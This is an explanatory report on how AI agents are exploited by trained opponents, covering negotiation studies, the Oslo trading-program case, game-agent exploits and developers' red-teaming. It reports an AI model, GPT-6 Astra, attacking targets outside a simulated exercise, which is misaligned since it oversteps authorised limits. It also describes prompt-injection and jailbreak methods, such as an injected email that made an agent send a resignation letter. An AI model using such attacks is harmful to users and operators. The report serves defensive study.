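The sellers exploited buyers only to the extent that their gains came at the buyers' expense. A contract with many terms lets both parties benefit by trading concessions on terms they value differently. In the two larger models at the standard rate, about 90% of the seller's gain on comparable deals came out of the buyer's share. At the faster rate, the buyer's loss was only about half of the seller's gain, because the contracts were also worth more in total. So a seller's profit alone can't show whether it has learned to exploit buyers or to find better contracts.

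One small seller trained at ten times the standard rate appeared to specialize. Its overall score rose by 0.050, but it scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the practice buyers, than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other trained sellers of that size, the gap was 0.032 to 0.079. The test included only one buyer from each family, so it is unclear whether the seller had adapted to habits shared by GPT models or to something specific to Terra.

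### Opponent shaping

The opponents described so far treated the target as fixed. In *opponent shaping*, the target is also learning, and the agent facing it chooses actions partly for their effect on what the target will learn to do.

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce players that both defect, and Piche and colleagues found this with models from several families. Agents trained with a 2018 method called LOLA instead learned *tit-for-tat*, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

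Piche and colleagues adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It uses each action's *advantage*, which is how much better a player did after the action than it typically would have done. Let A₁(t) be the agent's own advantage at step t and A₂(t) the other player's. Standard training encourages an action in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over earlier steps k,

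where γ discounts distant steps and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that β and γ are both 1, and that an action is worth 1 to the agent and 3 to the other player. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the action's weight is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7, so training strongly encourages it. If they add up to −2, the weight is 1 − 6 = −5, and training discourages the same generous action. The agent learns to help the other player when things have been going well and to stop when they have not.

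In the coin game, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points a round with each other. They lost narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0, while agents trained only to maximise both players' total score lost to greedy agents by 17.5 to 50.6. Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, as they had done with GPT-OSS. Over eight runs, the new opponents learned to cooperate, because the agents retaliated and the opponents gained nothing by being greedy.

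This is encouraging because it tests a finished defence against a new attack, which was done only in preliminary trials for the added prompt rules. However, the method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight original training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, failed. Retaliation also works only if the two sides meet repeatedly, so it would not help an agent that makes a single purchase from a stranger.

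An opponent can also exploit an agent by shaping how it learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained language-model agents that steered other learning agents into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In games that reward coordination, the same method led both sides to better results.

### Evidence that agents negotiate well

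Other studies give a more favourable picture of language-model negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that agents in simulated supply-chain negotiations reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the available value. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a rational benchmark. After accounting for delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the value and the benchmark 96.4%. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared several frontier models with 216 people in the same bargaining games. The models and the people earned similar total surpluses within their own groups, but purpose-built statistical agents earned more than either.

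*TERMS-Bench* (2026) is a more demanding test, with 1,800 negotiations per agent. It varies which side the agent plays, who opens and how the other party behaves, and it runs models at their highest available reasoning effort. In some conditions, a model that knew the other party's hidden characteristics did better than the researchers' computed benchmark strategy. But a fixed program decides the other party's prices and acceptances, and a language model only puts those decisions into words, so the other party cannot discover that a particular lie works and start using it.

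These results are compatible with those of Wang, Politi and colleagues, whose targets also got roughly even splits until the search began. A negotiator can perform well on average and still be highly exploitable, as the poker programs and KataGo were.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is one of two studies that measured exploitability directly. It tested agents in auctions, markets and public-goods games for which the researchers could calculate the equilibrium. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to opening offers and strategic pressure. This supports the findings on trained opponents with a different method, since the study compares agents with perfect play as well as with adversaries.

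*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) builds a *meta-game* in which each player's move is to choose an agent to negotiate for them. The pool of agents included nine variants of language models along with simpler agents. The OpenAI models o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable, while a simple strategy of refusing to budge exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models. The study could measure exploitability only against the agents in its pool, and its results date from 2025, several model generations ago.

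### Do newer models do better?

More capable models usually lose less, but no study shows that they avoid losses entirely. In Microsoft's market, the larger models sold at a loss far less often than Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues report that unpublished follow-up work found a similar pattern of vulnerability in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 resisted the optimised opponents better than the other targets in the trade game, but its average in the bargaining game was still negative. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra lost between 0.04 and 0.07 of their utility scale to the two larger Gemma sellers, which had never been trained against them.

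*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that stronger agents extract more from weaker ones, even as they increase the total value of the deals. A user with an older or cheaper model may therefore do worse as other people upgrade. But special training can let a weaker model exploit a stronger one, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did with GPT-OSS-120B.

None of these experiments trained an opponent against the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models may well resist the tactics described here, particularly false statements that a little reasoning would expose. But opponents would also be built from stronger models and trained to find tactics that still work.

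### What simple games leave out

The games make exploitation easy to measure partly because they remove ordinary safeguards. A real seller can check a claim about market prices, ask a colleague or refuse to deal with a buyer who lied last time. A buyer who invents regulations may face legal consequences. In the games, the only penalty for lying is a possible failure to agree, and the target has a few turns and no way to check what it is told.

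Simple software could also prevent the worst losses. If a program had blocked every offer below the target's limit in the bargaining game, no opponent could have earned more than 40 and no target could have ended below zero. But the target could still have lost all 20 points it would have earned from an even split. Such a check is harder to write when the limit is uncertain, as in a contract with ten terms whose value to the company depends on how they combine.

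Other features of real deployments favour the opponent. An agent that reads web pages, documents and long email threads gives an opponent many more places to put a misleading claim than a ten-turn game does. An opponent facing thousands of agents that run on the same model can also benefit from tactics that succeed only occasionally, especially when a failed attempt carries no penalty.

However, what an opponent learns in training may transfer poorly. Researchers knew exactly which model they faced and used the same game for training and evaluation, but an outsider may have neither advantage. The small Gemma seller's success depended heavily on which model was buying, which suggests that some learned advantages would disappear if the buyer model changed, although the other trained sellers kept theirs against buyers they had not trained against.

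## Have deployed agents been exploited this way?

In late 2007 and early 2008, two day traders on the Oslo stock exchange took real money from a trading program after learning how it reacted to their orders. An Oslo court convicted them of market manipulation, and Norway's Supreme Court later decided whether exploiting a program's predictable reactions is a crime.

### Two day traders and a trading program

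The program belonged to Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the American firm Interactive Brokers. It worked as a *market maker*, standing ready all day to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. The final judgment, the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes the program's weakness. It raised both prices every time someone bought from it and lowered both every time someone sold to it, however few shares changed hands and even if the other party took only some of the shares on offer.

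The traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did not know each other, and each noticed the pattern by watching orders and trades, so black-box access was enough. Information Age quoted Larsen as calling the system "fairly obvious" and saying, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves." The traders received confirmation when they had traded with Timber Hill, so they knew they had the right target.

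They first bought a fairly large block of shares from the program, then made a series of small purchases, each of which pushed its prices up again. Once the program was offering to buy at a high enough price, they sold everything back to it. They also did the reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price.

An example with invented numbers shows where the profit came from. Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and every trade moves both prices by 1 krone. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then ten shares each at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The program now offers to buy at 104. If it takes 520 shares at each price, the trader sells 520 at 104 and 520 at 103, for an average of 103.50. The 40 extra shares also cost 103.50 on average, so the trader breaks even on them. But buying them raised the program's prices, so the trader sells the first 1,000 shares for 2.50 more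 each than they cost, a profit of 2,500 kroner. If the program's prices had moved in proportion to the number of shares traded, buying those 40 shares would hardly have changed them.

The method worked only in shares that few people traded, because in busier shares other buyers and sellers would have disturbed the price. Larsen and Veiby used it on shares in the energy company Hafslund and the shipping companies Odfjell and Wilh. Wilhelmsen. They usually finished within a few minutes, and they sometimes lost money.

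The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms several times from December 2007. On 14 March 2008, the head of surveillance halted trading in Odfjell shares because the activity and price swings had become so large. Larsen's explanation, given in *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* (a Financial Times report reprinted by AmCham Norway), was that Larsen was "bored in Florida", waiting for the family to wake up, and placed some larger trades that attracted attention.

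### How much did they make?

Press reports give different sums, mainly because some count what the traders gained and others count what the first court confiscated. The published judgment identifies the traders only by letters, but the sentences in it match those TradeWinds reported for the named traders.

| Amount in Norwegian kroner | Veiby | Larsen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain before brokerage fees, from the judgment | 243,000 | 156,442 | 399,442 |
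| Gain reported when police charged them | 250,000 | 160,000 | 410,000 |
| Amount confiscated by the district court | 165,000 | 105,000 | 270,000 |

The second row, from Financial Planning's *Norwegian Day Traders Arrested for Cracking Brokerage Algorithm*, looks like a rounded version of the first. TradeWinds put the traders' profit at $50,000, close to the confiscated total of about $47,000. At the same exchange rate, the gain before fees was about $69,000. Brokerage fees probably explain at least part of the difference, since the Supreme Court noted that the traders' net gains were somewhat lower than the gross figures.

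The indictment listed 42 instances for Veiby and 30 for Larsen, so the average gain per instance was about 5,500 kroner, or just under $1,000. These are small sums for a trading firm, but the traders made them in less than five months by trading three stocks against one program.

### Is outwitting a program market manipulation?

The Oslo District Court convicted both traders in October 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two.

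Norwegian law, following an EU directive, bans trades that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secure an artificial price. All five judges agreed that the traders' conduct fitted both descriptions. Larsen and Veiby created the price swing themselves, unlike ordinary short-term traders, who only try to profit from swings. The resulting price was artificial because it came from the program's automatic response rather than from normal supply and demand. The judges also found that a brief distortion was enough. They relied on a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who had held a share's price at €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, after which the price soon settled at €80.15.

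The judges disagreed about whether to punish the conduct. Norwegian courts can acquit someone whose actions fit the wording of a criminal law if lawmakers did not mean to punish such actions. Justice Webster, writing for the majority, applied this principle with some doubt. Expert witnesses had testified that traders generally accepted such methods. Larsen and Veiby had traded openly and given no false information, and they had little power to harm the wider market. In its English summary, the Supreme Court of Norway (2012) said that they "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

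Webster also reasoned that a firm may sensibly automate its trading with an imperfect program and accept that some counterparties will profit from the program's fixed pattern, because a better program might cost more than the losses. Webster was reluctant to let criminal law restrict how other investors adapt to such a pattern.

Justice Tønder, in dissent, replied that the traders' only purpose was to profit from a price they had distorted. Tønder said they had revealed a flaw, but had also used it until somebody caught them, when they could have reported it to the financial regulator. Tønder also rejected the comparison with a bad human trader. A person who traded like the program would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not correct itself and the people responsible for it had not noticed the losses, so the traders could continue for months.

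Tønder's argument explains why a frozen agent is an unusually good target, but it does not settle who should bear the loss. Webster's view that Timber Hill had accepted a business risk is hard to dispute for the firm's own losses, but weaker for losses to people who never chose to use the program. Price swings in one of the shares affected the derivatives of the bank DnB NOR, and a manager there contacted the exchange several times during this period.

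The acquittal did not make it generally legal to manipulate a market through a program. A month later, Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, who had prosecuted the case, wrote in a set of slides, *Robotsaken* (2012), that whether it was legal would depend on the facts, noting the majority's doubts, the dissent and a new EU regulation on market abuse. Larsen's own lawyer was disappointed that the court had not clarified the guidelines, according to AmCham Norway's report.

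### Open challenges to OpenAI's Dota 2 agents

Unlike Timber Hill, OpenAI twice invited people to look for weaknesses in its agents. The agents played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy a building in each other's base.

The first agent played a one-against-one version of Dota 2. In August 2017, it beat several leading professionals, including Sumail, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors to a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked. In one, the player repeatedly lured computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map, until dozens were following and the agent's defensive tower fell. In another, the player used items that increased their speed at the start to get an early kill. In the third, the player landed several difficult attacks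 early on.

The chase comes closest to an adversarial policy, because it avoids the contest of skill the agent trained for. The early attacks required a lot of skill, so players who won with them may simply have outplayed the agent.

The second agent, OpenAI Five, controlled all five characters on its team. Just after the agent beat the world champions, OpenAI opened it to the public for four days in April 2019, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn how exploitable the agent was. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the agent did not learn during the event, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked.

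*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human players abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly started. Excluding those wins, OpenAI Five still won 99.0% of its games.

One team beat the bot ten times and three others won three games in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The claim about the three other teams can't be right if Berner and colleagues' totals are correct. They report that 29 teams shared 42 wins, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams. At most two of those teams could have won three games, and at least 24 must have won only once.

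Players had tried to pool what they learned. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told GamesBeat (*OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*) that the community had catalogued every weakness but found no exploit that was easy to carry out. The results support this, since only 115 players were on winning teams and 63% of them held the game's highest rank. If someone had found and shared an easy trick, many more ordinary players should have won.

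The Arena is good evidence that people couldn't quickly find a simple exploit, but it was a small search compared with training an adversary. Wang and colleagues' Go adversary played over a hundred times as many games in training as people played in the Arena's competitive mode. People also had only four days to find an exploit, and each game of Dota 2 takes about 45 minutes.

OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate against online players is a poor guide to how it would do against the best possible opponent. Berner and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch for two months, using about 20% as much computing as OpenAI Five had. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was not an adversarial policy, because it learned by self-play and became a better player. Even so, its win rate sets a high lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability.

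### Why AlphaStar played anonymously

The Arena's players knew which agent they faced. DeepMind arranged for players not to know when they faced AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent, which had already lost to an opponent who adapted to it. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in private matches. One of them, MaNa, then played a live game against a version with a more restricted view of the map. He won by exploiting a blatant failure in how it managed its units, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

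That July, AlphaStar began playing ranked games on the public European server. Players could opt in, but they were not told when they were facing the agent. Blizzard, the game's publisher, explained in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar performed when people used their usual mix of strategies. According to Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft II AI Will Soon Take On Regular Players*, DeepMind did not want players to tailor their strategies to the agent.

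Players soon began looking for AlphaStar. CGTN's *Where's AlphaStar?* (2019) reported that commentators on Reddit had picked out three accounts that seemed to play like a program. Their names were "barcodes", strings of capital I's and lower-case L's, which look nearly identical in the game. Scientific American reported that some players had noticed three accounts after AlphaStar had played 50 games.

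AlphaStar's ranking above 99.8% of human players came from these anonymous games. Anonymity was a reasonable choice for measuring ordinary strength, but it makes the ranking weak evidence of how AlphaStar would have done against people who had prepared for it. An opponent can use what it has learned about an agent only if it knows when it is facing that agent. Larsen and Veiby could identify the agent from their trade confirmations, while AlphaStar's opponents had to guess from its name and behaviour.

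Their success suggests that hiding an agent's identity protects it only temporarily if it has a recognisable style. But a player who recognised AlphaStar still needed repeated games against it to exploit it, and the ranked system chose each player's opponents.

### Did anyone train a program to find these weaknesses?

People found all the exploits in these cases themselves, without training a counter-policy. Larsen and Veiby watched a trading program, visitors to a tournament experimented with a game agent, and MaNa found AlphaStar's weakness during a match. The ring tactic in Go comes closest to a machine-made exploit in public use. It emerged from training an adversary, and Kellin Pelrine then used it online against KataGo.

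This pattern partly reflects what people can find without a computer's help. Timber Hill's program responded the same way to every trade, so a few trades were enough to reveal this. A weakness that appears only after a hundred carefully chosen moves is much harder to notice by watching. To train an opponent, an outsider would also have needed a copy of the program or a very large number of real trades, each of which could have lost money.

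The public record is also incomplete. The Oslo case became known because the trades set off alarms and prosecutors brought charges. A trader who exploited a program more quietly would have good reason to keep the method secret, and the program's owner might not want to publicize the loss. Larsen told the Financial Times about a later trade in which the bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower price limit on one of its programs. UBS asked Larsen to reverse the trade, and Larsen refused. Few people would have heard about it without that interview. We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often people exploit deployed agents, or whether anyone has privately trained a program to do so.

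### One weakness in many copies

The two traders in Oslo found the same weakness independently, and each could profit from it without the other's help. Such discoveries become more likely as more people deal with an agent. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a particular weakness, the chance that at least one person notices it is about 1% with 100 people and more than 99% with 50,000. Once one person publishes the weakness, everyone else can use it.

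Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The term is an analogy to farming, where a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole field of genetically identical crops. Foster worries about one example, people who rely on the same language model.

Sharing an agent can cause a much larger loss at once, even if it does not increase the average number of vulnerable organisations. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of containing a serious weakness. About ten companies will be vulnerable. If all 1,000 use the same agent, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average is ten in both cases.

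The shared agent also gives opponents more reason to search for weaknesses. If each company used a different agent, a weakness in one would be worth only what that company could lose, and the opponent would have to start again with the next. A weakness in the shared agent might work against all 1,000 companies, so an opponent could justify spending much more to find it, including on training a counter-policy. Companies can reduce this risk by giving their agents different instructions, tools and spending limits, but only if these change the behaviour that the opponent exploits.

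### Many users can also speed up repairs

Wide use also gives a developer more chances to notice a problem, and one correction can protect every copy. OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent lost a game on a Monday to Pajkatt, a professional who bought an unusual item early that the agent had never trained against. OpenAI added that choice to the training games, and by that Thursday an improved agent was beating another professional, Sumail. Timber Hill eventually stopped its program from changing prices after every trade regardless of the trade's size, and the majority of the Supreme Court counted that change as a benefit to the market.

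Whether faster detection makes up for the larger number of targets depends on what triggers detection. Suppose a developer notices an exploit after it has caused 100 losses. The total damage is then about 100 losses whether the agent has ten copies or 10,000, though the losses add up sooner with more copies. But if each loss looks like an ordinary bad deal, the developer may find the problem only at a review three months later. The damage then grows with the number of copies that opponents can reach.

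The Oslo trades were fairly easy to detect because they produced sharp price swings that quickly reversed. The exchange was also well placed to spot the pattern because it could see every trade in the shares, including those in which Timber Hill lost money. Even so, the traders continued for more than three months after the first alarms.

A company whose language-model agent accepts a poor price sees only its own deal. The model's provider handles requests from many companies and could look for the same unusual argument across their requests. But it may not know what each deal was worth to the customer, and it can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Those copies also stay vulnerable until their owners install a fix.

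## What do AI developers test for now?

AI developers now train programs to exploit their own agents, though no outsider is publicly known to have trained one against a deployed agent. Developers mainly use these programs to look for prompt injections, which an attacker might hide in an email, web page or file. They report the results in blog posts and in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

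### OpenAI's trained attacker

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack this agent. The attacker learns from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning. It succeeds when a prompt injection gets the agent to carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction. OpenAI has not published the exact reward, but says success is rare and comes late, because the agent may have to take many steps before the harm is done.

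Before settling on an attack, the attacker can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if needed. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has better information than an outsider would.

The trained attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and it used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

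OpenAI does counter-policy training against its own agent. It trains an attacker against that one agent, and the attacker learns whatever works on it, as the Go adversary did against KataGo. OpenAI has several advantages over an outside attacker, including white-box access, knowledge of the agent's defences and a great deal of computing power.

When the attacker finds a new type of injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it, focusing on the attacks that currently work. OpenAI released an agent trained this way to all Atlas users in December 2025. The company also uses the attacks it discovers to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt, and it can use techniques from real attacks in the same process. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo in a similar cycle.

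OpenAI did not say how often its attacker succeeded before or after the December update, so outsiders could not tell how much the update had helped. It said that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month and advised organisations to limit the damage an attack could do, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*.

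Some security experts doubted that testing with a trained attacker could fix the underlying problem. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argued that such testing catches obvious failures, but that agents need much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Atlas already had some limits of this kind. Users can run the agent without logging it in to their accounts, and it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions such as payments. These limits reduce the harm from attacks that nobody has found yet, while training against known attacks may not.

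### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Seven months later, the company published figures for a stronger attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection, while the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. The second condition matters because an agent that refuses everything is hard to hijack but useless. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email.

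OpenAI calls this self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are different models with different rewards. It more closely resembles the league in which DeepMind trained AlphaStar alongside exploiters. OpenAI used an amount of computing comparable to some of its largest *post-training* runs, which turn a model trained to predict text into a usable assistant.

GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. To test whether its skill carried over to scenarios it had not trained on, OpenAI had it attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of a published prompt injection contest. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A model tested only by humans would therefore have looked much safer than it was. GPT-Red's training also improved its attacks beyond what general ability provided. Against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, it stole data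 in more of the ten test scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is direct evidence that an attack prepared on a simulated copy can work on a real agent that handles money, although few outsiders would have such a close copy to practise on.

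OpenAI also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", whose success rate reached at least 95% against GPT-5.1 but was less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's *direct* injections, where the attacker writes to the model as its user, Sol failed only 0.05% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, whereas KataGo became noticeably weaker at normal Go after nine rounds of similar training.

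The 0.05% figure comes from scenarios kept out of training, but the attacker was the same one that had generated Sol's training attacks. A model's performance against an attacker that wasn't used in its training matters more.

### New attackers and repeated attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) partly answers that question. It includes tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful answers from a model. One test used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. In another, attackers that also played no part in training could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI counted Astra as successful in this test only if it resisted every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests.

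For *indirect* injections, which are hidden in third-party material, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, an eighteen-fold reduction in failures. OpenAI also says it ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. However, the card's robustness chapter gives no success rate for an attacker trained from the start against the finished Astra, which is the kind of test that repaired versions of KataGo kept failing.

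Adaptive attacks have also done better than fixed ones in tests of other companies' models. Google's security researchers built an automated system to attack Gemini because searching by hand was too slow (Google DeepMind, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that adapting the attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections the system had generated, while continuing to attack the model. Google also uses specialist human testers and outside programmes to find new attacks on the version of Gemini in its Workspace office software.

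The pattern is similar for jailbreaks of much newer models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted only if at least four of five judging models rated it successful. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never succeeded, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies. A model's score on a fixed list of attacks is therefore becoming less informative.

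The number of attempts matters as well. If every injection independently had a 0.21% chance of working, Astra's average failure rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have an 88% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Real attempts are not independent, because attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed easily on others. Measuring the effect of repeated attempts directly is therefore better, and some developers do this. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of attempts.

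| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
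| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The Claude figures are from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. Results depended heavily on where the agent worked. The same model resisted every attack in one setting, but repeated attacks usually succeeded in another. The attempts were also not independent. If they had been, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have given an 86% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts.

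The GPT figures come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It used 1,810 attacks collected in contests in early 2026, covering coding, the use of software tools and the control of a computer. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts in more than a quarter of scenarios on average, although only one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections had succeeded against it. The two results measure different things, and the lower figure alone would give a misleading impression of Sol's security. Astra's 8.5% probably also understates what a determined attacker could do, because the contests took place months before Astra's release and the attacks were not developed against it.

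Anthropic's newer models have done much better than Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, and still close to zero after 100 attempts, on a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. A rate that stays near zero over 100 attempts is stronger evidence than a low average, but good benchmark results don't show how a model would do against an attacker that had trained on it.

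Anthropic also invites outsiders to attack its agents. One of its system cards has separate sections on outside testers, attackers that adapt to the model, and a live "bug bounty", which pays people for the weaknesses they find. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, again covers prompt injection and includes testing by AISI. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so the September figures may no longer describe the model its customers use.

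### Government tests

Government bodies have concentrated on the same threat, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls *agent hijacking*. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which defines hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, and uses the term as another name for indirect prompt injection. CAISI worked with Gray Swan, AISI and several AI developers on a study of a large public contest in which people competed to attack agents. Such contests bring in many attackers with different ideas, which partly makes up for the fact that automated attackers tend to keep refining the first trick that works. GPT-Red's results suggest that human contestants still miss many attacks.

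AISI also runs its own tests before models are released, and these can contradict a developer's findings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which Astra received an ordinary cybersecurity exercise. Language models simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

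OpenAI's own test had produced the opposite result. OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking problems with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. It found that Sol made a serious attack on that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, though it warned that this did not prove Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Both tests were run without safeguards that normally protect against such behaviour, so neither gives the rate to expect in ordinary use. The disagreement is a good reason to have outsiders test a model with scenarios its developer did not design. Both tests measured what the agent would do on its own initiative. Neither included an opponent, so they do not show how much someone else could gain from the agent.

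### Losing money without being hijacked

An agent could pass all these tests and still steadily lose money to a counterparty that breaks no rule. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $500 for a machine part that costs $400 elsewhere. A seller practises against the same agent and learns that it always accepts the third offer if the price is within its limit. The seller then charges $480 every time. The agent has obeyed its instructions, and a manager asked to approve the purchase sees a permitted price. After 1,000 purchases, the company has overpaid by $80,000.

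Published safety tests do not appear to measure how much an agent loses to a counterparty acting within the rules. OpenAI lists no such test in the chapters on Astra's robustness, alignment and the monitoring of its reasoning. Anthropic describes the agentic safety tests for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as covering malicious use of the agent, influence operations and prompt injection. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.2 card has no heading about such a test either, but this is weaker evidence because the review concentrates on what is new. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

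One of OpenAI's tests comes close. It placed models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and recorded how often they did something harmful. One category was unauthorised transactions:

| Model | Without a confirmation policy | With a confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The confirmation policy specifies when the agent should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It helped Sol far more than Astra, which was already more careful. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use. The test would detect an agent that bought something without permission, but not one that overpaid for a purchase it had permission to make.

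The attack on Vendy comes closer still, because selling a $100 item for $0.50 is a financial loss. But OpenAI judged GPT-Red by whether it could make Vendy take three particular actions. OpenAI did not measure how much a customer could earn from Vendy over many purchases, or whether a customer could get unusually good prices through ordinary haggling.

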